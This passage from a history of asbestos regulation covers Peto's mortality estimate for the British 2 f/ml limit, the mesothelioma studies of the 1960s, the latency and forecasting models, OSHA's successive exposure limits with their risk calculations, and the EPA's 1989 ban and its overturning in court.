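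BOHS had estimated that 1% of workers would develop an early sign of one disease, whereas Peto estimated that 10% would die of an asbestos disease of any kind. Peto's estimate was worse in severity as well as number, since some of the workers BOHS counted would have lived for decades with little disability.

His estimate depended on several assumptions:

- Deaths from each asbestos disease are proportional to the dust level, with no safe threshold. Peto found this biologically plausible for cancer but thought that there might be a threshold for fatal asbestosis. If there is, 10% is too high.
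- Average dust levels at Rochdale had never exceeded 15 f/ml after 1931. The extra deaths were almost all among men who had started more than 20 years earlier, when hardly anyone was taking accurate measurements.
- A small number of deaths at one textile factory is a fair guide to the risk elsewhere. Peto called for studies of other workplaces.
- A light microscope counts the fibres that matter. He suspected that total counts with an electron microscope would be more relevant.
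- Workers spend fifty years at the limit. Few people stay in one trade for so long, and many factories would keep some distance below a legal maximum.

The assumption about dust is the easiest to test. If dust levels at Rochdale had been 26 f/ml where Peto assumed 15, each fibre would have been less dangerous than he thought, and the estimated 10% risk of death would fall to about 6%. If they had been 8 f/ml, the highest level in the 1968 mortality paper, the risk would rise to about 19%. These adjustments are crude because they scale every job and period by the same amount, but even the one most favourable to the company leaves a risk of death several times the 1% risk of early asbestosis that BOHS had accepted.

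In 1979 Peto told the company that he had always thought risks of 1% or 2% "quite acceptable". By his proportional rule, a 1% risk of death corresponds to 0.2 f/ml and a 2% risk to 0.4 f/ml. Even for someone who accepted those risks, the limit of 2 f/ml was therefore five to ten times too high.

### The case for leaving the limit alone

Managers at Rochdale saw a draft of Peto's paper in September 1977. One complained that there seemed to be "no end to the assumptions and extrapolations" that Peto would make. Another thought that refusing permission to publish would do more harm than good, so they asked for changes instead. They wanted Peto to delete a section on how chrysotile moves to the lining of the lungs, where mesothelioma usually starts, or at least to label it as speculation. They also wanted him to write that mesothelioma depends on dose, and that a brief exposure creates an appreciable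 risk only at very high dust levels. Peto refused to change the chrysotile section or his dust estimates, but he accepted some of their other suggestions. The company wrote to the *Lancet* that he had underestimated past dust levels, but withdrew the letter shortly before publication.

The managers had an obvious interest in keeping the limit, but they were right that the paper relied heavily on extrapolation. It used a small number of deaths, at a factory whose past dust levels were disputed, to predict the risk at exposures lower than those of the men who had died. Nobody had shown that workers exposed only to 2 f/ml were dying in large numbers. A regulator who required direct human evidence before imposing a costly change would not have found it in the paper.

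But the same regulator would have found no direct evidence for the existing limit either. BOHS had also extrapolated from a small number of men at the same factory, using the same doubtful dust records, and had ignored the diseases that take longest to appear. The managers' objections to Peto's 10% therefore also applied to the society's 1%. Waiting was a poor way to settle the matter because, with a median latency of 32 years, half of the mesotheliomas in people who started work in 1969, when the limit came in, would not have appeared until after 2001.

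Peto was more outspoken in private, telling a trade unionist in a letter that the BOHS standard was "wildly wrong". He later regretted having criticised it "far too obliquely" in the *Lancet*. Tweedale attributes this restraint to Peto's position as a relatively junior academic among powerful professional and commercial interests. Peto also sat briefly on the society's asbestos subcommittee. Tweedale writes that Peto's criticisms there disrupted plans for another limit that would have suited the industry.

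### The American review

The United States had also adopted 2 f/ml by then. In the autumn of 1979, two federal agencies set up a joint committee to review the evidence since 1976. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) does research and recommends limits, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the legal limits. The committee had four members from NIOSH and three from OSHA. Richard Lemen, who later wrote the history of American asbestos policy with Landrigan, led it. Robbins, the director of NIOSH, announced its findings in *NIOSH Testimony on New Asbestos Standard* (1980).

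The committee called the 2 f/ml limit "grossly inadequate". In its memorandum, reprinted in NIOSH's *Asbestos Publications* (1992), it objected that BOHS had designed the limit only to minimise asbestosis, and that newer data from the British study population strongly suggested it would not do even that. It added that researchers had found asbestos disease at every exposure level they had studied, including in people who had worked with asbestos for less than three months, and that a straight line seemed to best fit the relationship between dose and disease. It therefore concluded that no safe level existed.

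The point about BOHS was hard to answer, since the society had never claimed to have calculated the risk of cancer. The claim that no level is safe went further than the data. The committee acknowledged that there was no adequate information on workers exposed below 2 f/ml and followed for long enough. It considered a precise dose-response curve impossible, partly because methods of measuring dust had changed so much in thirty years. It relied instead on the straight line and on cases among workers' families and neighbours, whose exposure was light or intermittent. However, someone shaking out dusty work clothes may briefly breathe far more than 2 f/ml.

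In his letter to OSHA, Robbins dropped this caution. He wrote that the group had reaffirmed that exposure below 2 f/ml, and even below 0.1, causes several types of cancer. This may well be true, and a no-threshold model predicts it, but the committee had inferred it without direct evidence from workers followed at those levels.

The committee recommended that employers stop using asbestos where it was not essential and switch to safer substitutes where these existed. For the remaining exposures it proposed a limit of 0.1 f/ml, one twentieth of the existing limit. It chose this number because light microscopes could not reliably measure lower concentrations, and warned that there was no scientific basis for expecting the new limit to prevent every asbestos cancer. By Peto's 1978 estimate, fifty years of exposure at 0.1 f/ml would kill about one worker in 200.

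### One fibre per millilitre

The Simpson Committee's final report of 1979 was less strict. It recommended limits of 1 f/ml for chrysotile, 0.5 for amosite and 0.2 for crocidolite, and kept the requirement to reduce exposure further where reasonably practicable. Amosite would no longer share the chrysotile limit. The committee wanted the new chrysotile limit to start on 1 December 1980, but the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw British workplace safety, invited comments first, and the limit had not changed by that date.

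The documentary *Alice – A Fight for Life*, which prompted Doll's visit to Rochdale to reassure the workers, aired in July 1982. Tweedale writes that the government had quietly sidelined the Simpson recommendations, then implemented the lower limit within days of the broadcast. The government can only have announced the limit in that time, because in October a minister told Parliament that the new limits would begin on 1 January, 25 months later than the committee had proposed.

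The film probably explains the timing of the government's action, although the minister also mentioned two draft European directives on asbestos then under negotiation. The committee had already chosen the 1 f/ml limit three years earlier. Under Peto's proportional rule, halving the limit would halve the risk of asbestos-related death, to about 5% for men who spent fifty years at the new maximum. This was five times the 1% risk that BOHS had aimed for, and the BOHS target was for early asbestosis rather than death.

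## Mesothelioma and the workers outside the factories

The British limits for chrysotile were based on evidence from a single textile factory. But the Britons at highest risk of mesothelioma today are former carpenters, plumbers and electricians, and the disease has also killed people who only lived near a mine or washed a relative's overalls. Three studies published between 1960 and 1965 showed how far the danger extended. They drew their subjects from hospital patients or a trade union's membership list instead of a company's files.

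### The Asbestos Hills

Mesothelioma was an obscure disease when ACGIH adopted its first asbestos limit. Selikoff notes in the 1977 review *Cancer Risk of Asbestos Exposure* that the international list of causes of death had no separate code for it. Published autopsies suggested it might account for between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 deaths.

It was therefore unusual for doctors in South Africa to collect 33 cases of mesothelioma of the lining of the lungs. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described the patients, 22 men and 11 women aged 31 to 68. All but one had probably breathed crocidolite, most of them in the Asbestos Hills west of Kimberley, a district of small mines and mills. According to Selikoff, many had breathed the dust decades earlier through what people would now call environmental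 exposure. Since the disease seldom appears within 15 years of first exposure, the youngest patient had probably breathed the dust by the age of about 16.

Selikoff reports 47 cases, 45 of them in people who could have been exposed to asbestos. Sleggs, Marchand and Wagner mention eight more in *Diffuse Pleural Mesotheliomas in South Africa*, so the team presumably kept finding patients.

The paper had no comparison group. Healthy people in the Asbestos Hills would also have remembered being exposed to asbestos, so a history of exposure in 32 of 33 patients proves little by itself. Doctors rarely saw the tumour elsewhere in South Africa, which was stronger evidence, but this could partly reflect where they looked, because a research unit for dust diseases had made the diagnoses. The study raised a strong suspicion that crocidolite caused the tumour, but it could not give a rate, and it left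 open whether chrysotile also caused it.

### The insulators' union

Four years later, Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964) reported in *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* how often a different group died of cancer. They took the 632 men who belonged to the insulation workers' union in the New York area at the start of 1943 and traced them to the end of 1962. Cancer of the lung or pleura killed 45 of them, compared with 6.6 expected from national death rates. Three of the pleural tumours were mesotheliomas, and a fourth man had mesothelioma of the abdomen. Another 12 men died of asbestosis.

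These men did the same kind of work as the shipyard pipe coverers in Fleischer and Drinker's wartime survey, most of whom were recent recruits. X-rays that Selikoff's team took of 1,117 New York insulators in 1963 suggest that the survey missed how common asbestosis becomes decades after men start the work. Of 346 men who had started less than ten years earlier, 36 had signs of asbestosis, all in the mildest grade. Of 121 who had started at least 40 years earlier, 114 had it.

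The same 632 men had suffered four mesotheliomas up to 1962 and a total of 35 by the end of 1974. The disease caused about one in 60 of their deaths up to 1962 and about one in six over the next 12 years. Researchers who ended the study in 1962 would have accurately reported that mesothelioma was a minor cause of death among insulators.

Selikoff then extended the method to the whole union in the United States and Canada, which had 17,800 members at the start of 1967. About 120 local branches told the researchers whenever a member died. *Latency of Asbestos Disease among Insulation Workers* (Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman, 1980) reports 2,271 deaths in ten years, compared with 1,659 expected. Lung cancer caused 486 of the deaths, between four and five times the expected number, and mesothelioma caused 175.

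### Patients of the London Hospital

A pathologist, Hourihane, re-examined all the specimens that the London Hospital had labelled as mesothelioma over the previous 50 years, and confirmed 83 cases. Newhouse and Thompson (1965), in *Mesothelioma of Pleura and Peritoneum Following Exposure to Asbestos*, then investigated where these patients had lived and worked. They obtained full histories for 76 and compared these with the histories of 76 patients from the same hospital who had other diseases.

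The South African study had no such comparison group. Of the 76 patients with mesothelioma, 40 had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with nine of the 76 people in the comparison group. The odds of such contact were about eight times as high among the mesothelioma patients (40/36 divided by 9/67), a difference that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand.

Newhouse and Thompson also had 17 suspected cases that turned out, under the microscope, to be something else, and none of the 17 had any known exposure to asbestos. If a suspected diagnosis had made patients or their relatives search their memories harder for asbestos exposure, some should have been reported among these 17 too. The group is small, though, and at the rate in the comparison patients, only two would have had any exposure to report.

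Of the 40 patients with contact, 31 had worked with asbestos and nine had only shared a home with an asbestos worker. Eleven of the other 36 had lived within half a mile of an asbestos plant. The evidence is weaker for neighbours than for households, because many healthy Londoners also lived near such plants and nobody knew how much dust had reached the patients' homes.

Later studies strengthened the evidence that asbestos exposure at home could cause mesothelioma. *Malignant pleural mesothelioma in Italy* covers 811 cases from the shipbuilding area around Trieste between 1968 and 2008. Of the 94 women among them, 34 had cleaned the work clothes of relatives who handled asbestos. That is nearly half of the 72 women who gave enough information to be classified.

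The remaining 25 London patients had no known contact with asbestos. Some had probably forgotten a job that involved it or never known it was in the dust, and a few tumours may have had another cause. In a British survey of cases from 1967 and 1968, Greenberg and Davies (1974) found about 120 definite mesotheliomas a year, including 38 cases with no history of exposure. The cases clustered in areas where industry used a lot of asbestos, but the researchers could not tell whether asbestos had caused the clusters or doctors there had become more alert to the disease.

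### What a payroll leaves out

Researchers could not have found most of this in a factory's records, which did not list workers' wives or neighbours. Insulators moved between contractors and building sites, so no single employer had a record of a 30-year career, but the union kept a man on its books whoever he worked for. The union also gave researchers many more men to study. Doll had 198 long-serving men at Rochdale, while more than 12,000 insulators passed the 20-year mark before or during the ten years of the American study.

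Until 1969, the British dust regulations reinforced this narrow view, since they did not cover work outside factories. Tweedale writes that even inside factories, the regulations treated the dust as dangerous only in the dustiest processes.

Death certificates undercounted deaths from asbestos disease. Selikoff and colleagues checked the insulators' certificates against hospital records, X-rays and tissue samples. They attributed 175 deaths to mesothelioma, but the certificates gave it as the cause of only 104. They attributed 168 deaths to asbestosis, but the certificates gave it as the cause of only 78. A company doctor who read only the certificates of former employees would have missed about 40% of the mesotheliomas, even if he had traced every man.

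But union and hospital records contained no dust measurements. Selikoff admits that hardly anyone had measured the air these workers breathed in the 1920s, 1930s and 1940s. His studies could show that insulators were dying, but not what concentration of dust they had been exposed to. A committee setting a limit in fibres per millilitre needed both. The factories could at least offer an estimate of past dust, which is probably one reason the British hygienists still relied on Rochdale in 1968, four years after Selikoff's results appeared.

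Factory employment records could be valuable when outsiders analysed them for the right period. Selikoff later followed 933 workers hired between 1941 and 1945 by an American plant that used amosite. Some stayed for only days or weeks while they waited to join the forces. Of the 249 who worked there for three months or less, 16 had died of lung cancer by the end of 1973, compared with 4.1 expected. None of the 249 had died of mesothelioma, but nine workers who stayed longer had.

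Indirect evidence suggests that dust levels in the plant often reached 50 f/ml or more. At that level a worker would accumulate 12.5 fibre-years in three months, as much as in six years at the later British limit, so the finding does not mean that three months of light exposure quadruples the risk of lung cancer. Still, if short spells of very heavy dust could raise the risk this much, a limit on the average dust in permanent factory jobs would do little to protect a man who occasionally cut or stripped insulation on a building site.

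### A risk that keeps rising

The union study was large enough to show how the risk of mesothelioma changes with time. Julian Peto analysed it with two of the American researchers. Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, found that a simple formula described the death rate:

death rate = b × t^k

Here t is the number of years since a person first worked with asbestos. The exponent k sets how steeply the rate climbs with time, and the researchers estimated it at 3.2. The constant b scales the rate according to how much asbestos people breathed, for how long and of what type. For insulators who started between 1922 and 1946, b was 4.37 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 2.3 deaths per 1,000 men a year 30 years after they started.

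The table sets the formula, calculated at the middle of each period, beside the deaths in the union between 1967 and 1976.

| Years since first exposure | Man-years observed | Mesothelioma deaths | Observed deaths per 1,000 men a year | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 34,066 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 20–24 | 31,268 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 25–29 | 20,657 | 32 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 30–34 | 11,598 | 32 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
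| 35–39 | 5,403 | 34 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 40–44 | 3,160 | 20 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

There were no mesotheliomas in the first 15 years. The formula's predictions are too high in the early rows, partly because most of those men had started after the war, and their generation had a lower risk than the men whose data Peto and his colleagues used to fit it. The formula probably also overstates the risk in the first 15 years for any generation, since a tumour takes time to grow before a doctor can find it.

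Doubling t multiplies the rate by 2^3.2, or about 9.2. An insulator's yearly risk of dying from mesothelioma is therefore about 0.6 in 1,000 at 20 years and 5.9 in 1,000 at 40 years. The difference in total deaths is larger because the deaths accumulate. If nothing else killed them, about 3 of 1,000 such men would die of mesothelioma in the first 20 years and about 54 in the first 40, so a study that stopped at 20 years would miss about 51 of the 54 deaths.

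An early result from a smaller workforce with lighter exposure would be almost worthless. Suppose a factory has 500 workers and its dust makes b a tenth of the insulators' value. The expected number of mesotheliomas after 20 years is 0.15, so a researcher would have a six in seven chance of finding none. By 40 years the expected number is nearly three. Selikoff and colleagues recommended following workers for at least 35 to 40 years, and Selikoff's main complaint about Doll's early results was also that the follow-up was too short.

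The factor of nine depends on the exponent, which is uncertain. Peto and his colleagues gave it a standard error of 0.36 and preferred to say that it lay between 3 and 4, which would make the ratio 8 to 16. An exponent of 2.5 also fitted tolerably and would make the ratio about 6. They also tried the formula b × (t − 10)², which assumes that the rate is zero for the first ten years and then rises with the square of the remaining time. This formula fitted the early years better and again gives a ratio of nine, because the squared term is 10² at 20 years and 30² at 40. The conclusion about short studies holds under either formula.

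The same exponent fitted four other groups of workers, including Australian crocidolite miners and people at an English factory that used mainly chrysotile. This support is limited, because one group had only seven mesotheliomas and another 14, and many different curves would fit so few deaths.

The researchers also explained why very different careers might produce similar curves. If each inhaled fibre adds a risk that grows with the cube of the time since it entered the lung, the death rate after a brief exposure also rises with the cube of time, because all the fibres entered at about the same time. During steady exposure, new fibres keep adding to the risk, so the death rate rises with the fourth power of time. Most careers lie between the two.

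Age at first exposure made almost no difference to the mesothelioma rate at a given time since first exposure, but it makes a large difference to lifetime risk because younger people have more years ahead of them. Peto and colleagues calculated that an insulator who started work at 20 had about a 15% chance of dying from mesothelioma before the age of 80. The chance was 7% for those who started at 30, 3% at 40, and less than 1% at 50. By the same logic, a child in an asbestos worker's home would run a greater lifetime risk than the mother who breathed the same air. Peto and colleagues suggested that mesothelioma might be the main cancer risk from asbestos for people first exposed in childhood.

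### British forecasts

If the risk keeps rising for 40 years, a country's future deaths depend mostly on people who have already breathed the dust. British researchers understood this in the early 1980s, but their published outlook was mild. In *Mortality from mesothelioma of the pleura during 1968-78 in England and Wales*, Gardner, Acheson and Winter (1982) found that deaths had risen by about 75% in 11 years, to almost 200 men a year. The worst areas for men were mainly ports that built and repaired ships. The researchers concluded that deaths had probably not yet peaked, and noted that the use of amphiboles had fallen rapidly since the mid-1960s.

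Gardner, Jones and colleagues (1985) reported in *Mesothelioma of the peritoneum during 1967-82 in England and Wales* that cases of the abdominal form of the disease had risen from 15–20 a year to 30–50. They expected "some further increase" before the decline in asbestos use brought an improvement.

Both papers were right that mesothelioma would increase, but neither estimated by how much, and a reader could easily have imagined a modest rise followed by a decline. Gilham, Rake and colleagues report in *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain* that the disease killed 2,542 people in Britain in 2015, more than twelve times the figure of almost 200 for 1978. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes women, Scotland and tumours outside the pleura, and doctors had become better at recognising the disease. But even if the true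 number in 1978 had been 600, deaths would have quadrupled.

The 1980s papers covered the industries of the past, but the largest wave of deaths was coming from the building trades. *The European mesothelioma epidemic* (Peto, Decarli and colleagues, 1999) notes that asbestos imports to European Union countries peaked in the early to mid-1970s and stayed high until 1980. Factory dust limits became stricter over this period, while many countries left the people who used the products, particularly builders, with almost no protection.

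The lungs of British workers still contain evidence of this difference. Gilham and colleagues used an electron microscope to count amphibole fibres in lung tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with lung cancer or a collapsed lung. Among men born between 1940 and 1954, carpenters had an average of 154 fibres per milligram of dry lung. Plumbers, electricians and painters had 88, and men in a group made up mainly of factory workers had 49. Men and women who had never done a risky job had about 17. The average for carpenters comes from only 12 men, and its uncertainty interval runs from 68 to 347, so the threefold gap between carpenters and factory workers is very approximate. (Chrysotile hardly appears in these counts, because it leaves the lung too quickly for the method to measure past exposure.)

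By 1995 Peto and other researchers had produced a much more alarming forecast, in which deaths among British men would peak around 2020 and men born in the late 1940s would be the worst affected. The 1999 paper applied a similar method to seven European countries. The researchers assumed that the death rate rises with age along the same curve for every generation, multiplied by a constant specific to that generation. They could then estimate the constant from a generation's deaths at younger ages and use the curve to project its deaths at older ages.

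The researchers fitted the model to deaths from 1970 to 1989 and tested it on the following years. It predicted 9,686 deaths from pleural cancer, and there were 9,672. The match is close, but most of the men who died in those years belonged to generations already well represented in the data used to fit the model. For men born around 1950, they had data on only 199 deaths, all between the ages of 40 and 44. For men born around 1955, they assumed half the risk of the previous generation.

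The model predicted about 1,750 pleural cancer deaths a year among British men in 2015–19. Not all mesothelioma deaths are coded as pleural cancer, and the paper's conversion ratio of 1.62 implies about 2,800 male mesothelioma deaths a year. The actual total for 2015 was 2,542 including women, so the forecast for men was at least 10% too high, and the error is larger when women are excluded. Some of the error may come from the ratio, which was based on coding practices from 1986 to 1991. The forecast was still a good one, given that it was made at least 16 years in advance, while deaths from the disease were rising.

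Younger people face a far lower risk of mesothelioma. Gilham and colleagues estimate a lifetime risk of about 1 in 10,000 for people born since 1965 who never did a risky job. The risk for carpenters born in the 1940s is almost a thousand times higher.

### The American projection

Forecasters in the United States made a larger error in the opposite direction. In 1978 a draft report from two federal research institutes projected 2 million early cancer deaths from past asbestos exposure over the next 30 years, or about 67,000 a year. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, made the figure famous in a speech.

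Nolan and Schachtman (2026), in *Submission to the EPA's Request for Additional Information*, call the projection fallacious and irresponsible. They defend chrysotile and are arguing against an American ban, so their wording deserves some caution, but they are right that the projection was far too high. Lemen and Landrigan, who favour a ban, put the yearly American toll at only about a fifth of the projected average, and even the much higher GBD estimate for 2023 is little more than half of it. The projection seems to have been between two and five times too high, although neither estimate covers exactly the same 30 years.

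According to Nolan and Schachtman, the mistake was to assume that anyone who had worked with asbestos ran the same risk as an insulation worker. Selikoff reported about 335 more lung cancers than expected and 144 mesotheliomas among the 2,003 members of the insulators' union who died between 1967 and 1975. Together, these asbestos cancers accounted for about 24% of the deaths. For asbestos to cause 2 million cancer deaths in 30 years at that rate, more than 8 million people with an insulator's exposure would have to die in that time. Selikoff cites an official estimate of about 1 million current and former asbestos workers. In his own review, he predicted an "extraordinary number" of lung cancers only to the extent that other workers had breathed as much dust as the groups he had studied.

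The wording of the original study may have encouraged the error. In 1964 Selikoff and colleagues called the insulators' exposure "relatively light" and intermittent. A reader who accepted this could have thought that insulators were a cautious choice of standard and that factory workers would fare worse. Nolan and Schachtman now describe the same men as heavily exposed, and to the most dangerous types of fibre. The forecasters of 1978 had no measurements from the relevant years, so they could do little to check which description was correct.

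## Limits and bans in the United States and Europe since 1971

American regulators began trying to reduce workers' exposure to asbestos in 1971, seven years before the 1978 forecasts of deaths from past exposure. OSHA cut the legal limit from 12 f/ml in 1971 to 0.1 f/ml in 1994, by which time it was publishing an estimate of how many workers would die from exposure at the legal limit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which can prohibit products, tried to ban nearly all uses of asbestos in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban.

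### From 12 f/ml to 2

The table lists OSHA's limits and the main reason for each. Its sources are OSHA's rules and *The History of OSHA's Asbestos Rulemakings and Some Distinctive Approaches* (2001), by Martonik, Nash and Grossman, three Labor Department staff.

| Date issued | Limit (f/ml) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 1971 | 12 | OSHA copied an existing federal standard |
| December 1971 | 5 (emergency) | New evidence of disease |
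| June 1972 | 5, then 2 from July 1976 | Mainly to prevent asbestosis; the delay gave industry time |
| November 1983 | 0.5 (emergency) | Estimated cancer deaths; a court struck it down in 1984 |
| June 1986 | 0.2 | The lowest level OSHA considered feasible |
| August 1994 | 0.1 | The lowest level that employers could reliably measure |

OSHA took its first limit, 12 f/ml, from the existing rules for federal contractors rather than choosing it on health grounds. The figure came from a proposal that ACGIH made in 1968 and later dropped. For its first two years, OSHA could adopt existing standards without consulting the public.

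In November 1971 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, petitioned for an emergency limit of 2 f/ml. On Selikoff's advice it also asked for rules on how to do the work, because measurements of airborne asbestos were unreliable and experts did not agree on a protective limit. OSHA responded within weeks, but it set the limit at 5 f/ml and issued instructions on respirators.

The permanent standard of 1972 kept the limit at 5 f/ml for four years, then reduced it to 2 f/ml, the figure BOHS had derived from the Rochdale records. Its preamble was two pages long and cited no specific study. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Asbestos, Tremolite, Anthophyllite, and Actinolite* (1986) explains that the agency had hoped the 1972 limits would provide some incidental protection against cancer.

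The unions challenged the four-year delay. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld most of the standard, but ruled that where the facts could not settle a question, OSHA had to admit that it was making a policy choice and give its reasons. OSHA's later estimates suggest how much the delay increased workers' risk. A 25-year-old who spent one year at 5 f/ml had a 7.4 in 1,000 chance of dying from an asbestos cancer, compared with 3.0 in 1,000 at 2 f/ml.

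In 1975 OSHA proposed a limit of 0.5 f/ml. By then its policy was to assume that nobody could demonstrate a safe level for a carcinogen, and to set the limit as low as industry could achieve. Most of the companies that commented said they could not achieve 0.5, six members of Congress objected, and OSHA never held a hearing. In 1976 NIOSH recommended 0.1 f/ml. According to Lemen and Landrigan, NIOSH added that only a ban could guarantee protection against the cancers asbestos causes.

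### Estimating the deaths

In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected OSHA's policy for carcinogens in a case about benzene. The ruling required OSHA to find, before issuing a permanent standard, that workers faced a significant risk and that the standard would reduce it. Lemen and Landrigan call the ruling a major impediment, and it gave companies another ground for challenging a rule. But it also made OSHA estimate how many workers would die from exposure at 2 f/ml, a figure OSHA had never given them.

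It first did so in 1983, after 17 unions had asked for an emergency limit of 0.1 f/ml. OSHA (1983) found that people working under the existing limit faced a "grave danger" of incurable cancer and asbestosis, and ordered employers to reduce the dust to 0.5 f/ml. It estimated that six months at the lower level would prevent 210 cancer deaths. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the order down in March 1984, partly because the judges thought such a sophisticated estimate needed public scrutiny first.

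The 1986 rule, which followed public hearings, contains the full calculation. OSHA assumed that each fibre-year adds 1% to a worker's risk of lung cancer, starting ten years after first exposure, so 45 years at 2 f/ml (90 fibre-years) would add about 90%. For mesothelioma it used a formula similar to Peto's, with risk proportional to the dust level. It also assumed one extra digestive-tract cancer for every ten extra lung cancers. The table gives the predicted deaths per 1,000 workers who start at 25 and are exposed at the stated level for 45 years.

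| Dust level (f/ml) | Lung cancer | Mesothelioma | Digestive cancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 185 | 61 | 19 | 265 |
| 5 | 103 | 35 | 10 | 149 |
| 2 | 44 | 16 | 4.4 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 |

The first national limit, 12 f/ml, is higher than any level in the table. The model predicts that more than a quarter of people who spent a full career at that limit would have died from asbestos cancers. At 2 f/ml it predicts 6.4%, comparable to Peto's 10% for fifty years, which included deaths from asbestosis. The two estimates are not independent, because the Rochdale study was one of the six on which OSHA based its mesothelioma formula.

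(Martonik and colleagues give a risk of about 3 per 1,000 at 0.2 f/ml, and Lemen and Landrigan repeat it. In the rule itself, that is roughly the risk at 0.1.)

OSHA's risk estimates are much less precise than they look. In a July letter, OSHA (1999) acknowledged that the true figure for lung cancer could be anywhere from 0.3% to 30% per fibre-year. The six mesothelioma studies gave values from 0.07 to 12 times the value OSHA used. Exposure to 0.1 f/ml for 45 years would kill fewer than one worker in 1,000 if both figures are at the bottom of their ranges, and about 80 in 1,000 if both are at the top.

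Some of the spread in the mesothelioma results may come from the type of asbestos. Crump, a risk analyst, told OSHA's hearing that three studies of workers exposed to mixed fibres showed about twenty times as much risk per fibre as three studies of mainly chrysotile. He proposed a value for chrysotile one fifth of OSHA's. OSHA replied that two of the chrysotile studies had only three mesotheliomas between them. It also expected most future exposure to come from demolition, renovation and the removal of old insulation, which generally contained amphiboles. Crump conceded that he had not considered mixed fibres in removal work.

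OSHA's point about future exposure was a good reason to use one value for all workers, but it does not show that chrysotile is as dangerous as the amphiboles. The choice of value made little difference to the case for a lower limit. Using Crump's value reduces the predicted deaths at 0.2 f/ml only from 6.7 to about 5.4 per 1,000, because most of those deaths are from lung cancer.

### Why the limit stopped at 0.1

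OSHA considered the remaining risk at 0.2 f/ml significant, but said that industry could not feasibly go lower. Unions then sued because they thought the limit too high, and manufacturers because they thought it too low. The manufacturers also objected that OSHA had included smokers in its estimates, which raised the predicted number of lung cancers. OSHA replied that employers had to protect smokers too.

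In 1988 the appeals court in Washington upheld most of the rule but asked OSHA to explain why a limit of 0.1 was not feasible. Most workers exposed to asbestos were car mechanics, whose exposure when cleaning brakes was already below that level. The court also told OSHA to reconsider several protective measures the agency had rejected, because the new limit still left a significant risk.

In its final response, in August 1994, OSHA set a limit of 0.1 f/ml for all industries. By then it accepted that lower levels were feasible for employers. According to the July 1999 letter, it stopped at 0.1 because nobody could reliably measure lower levels under workplace conditions.

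To reduce the remaining risk, OSHA added work rules that apply whatever the dust count. Employers must wet the asbestos, clean up with filtered vacuum cleaners and train their workers. Building owners must assume that insulation installed before 1981 contains asbestos unless tests show otherwise. This was close to what the AFL-CIO had requested 23 years earlier. OSHA could not calculate how much the work rules would help, so its estimate of 3.4 deaths per 1,000 is for the limit alone. The risk should be lower for people protected by the full rules.

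Even so, an OSHA letter of October 1995 described an exposure limit as the highest level a worker could breathe "without incurring the risk of adverse health effects". Douglas Ellmann, a Michigan lawyer, pointed out in 1999 that this contradicted the asbestos rule. OSHA (1999) agreed, called the description imprecise, and confirmed that it still expected 3.4 deaths per 1,000 workers after a working lifetime at the limit, or 2.3 after 20 years.

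So OSHA no longer presented its limit as safe, but it had not decided that the remaining risk was acceptable either. Unlike ACGIH in 1971, it estimated the cancer risk, called it significant and tolerated it because lower exposures were difficult to measure. The law still requires OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that no employee suffers material harm over a working life.

The July 1999 letter was a reply to William Dyson, an industrial hygienist in North Carolina, who had asked whether anyone had confirmed the predicted risk by observation. OSHA answered that confirming it would require following an extremely large group of workers for decades, and that the agency could not wait that long to act.

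Among 10,000 people who spent 45 years at 0.1 f/ml, the model predicts 23 lung cancer deaths beyond the roughly 500 that would happen anyway. Chance alone would commonly change the total by about 22 in either direction. The eight predicted mesotheliomas would be easier to notice, but most would appear only when the workers were old. Dyson also asked at what level the danger would practically disappear. OSHA had not analysed this and said it did not need to for its purposes.

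### The 1989 ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) allowed the EPA to regulate asbestos products themselves. The agency had already banned most sprayed asbestos in buildings under a different law. In 1986 it proposed to prohibit asbestos-cement pipe, roofing felt, floor tiles and clothing, and to phase out everything else over ten years through permits that allowed less asbestos each year. The final rule of 1989 banned most asbestos products in stages.

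Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. At the time, TSCA required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately, and the court held that the EPA had not shown that a ban met this test. The agency had compared a ban with taking no further action, without properly assessing the options in between. The court also criticised it for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might work less well. The court did not find that asbestos was safe, but its ruling in effect gave controlled use priority over prohibition, because the EPA had to show that milder controls would not be enough before it could ban a product.

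New uses of asbestos stayed banned, as did a handful of products, including flooring felt and several kinds of asbestos paper. Companies could still sell asbestos cement pipe, floor tiles and brake linings. American consumption still fell, according to Lemen and Landrigan, from more than 700,000 tons a year in the 1960s and 1970s to 14,600 tons in 2000, and imports were down to 343 tons in 2015. They attribute the decline to regulation, bans on particular uses and lawsuits by sick workers. By 2015 nearly all the asbestos still being used went to the chlor-alkali industry, for diaphragms in the cells that produce chlorine.

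*EPA Seeks Information to Develop TSCA Regulation for Legacy Uses* (2026), a law firm's commentary in the National Law Review, argues that the 1991 decision discouraged the EPA from regulating existing chemicals for decades. Campaigners for a stronger law often used asbestos as their main example. In 2016 Congress removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome measure. The EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, the EPA must regulate the chemical so that the risk is no longer unreasonable, though it still considers costs when choosing how.

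### The 2024 ban and the asbestos already in buildings

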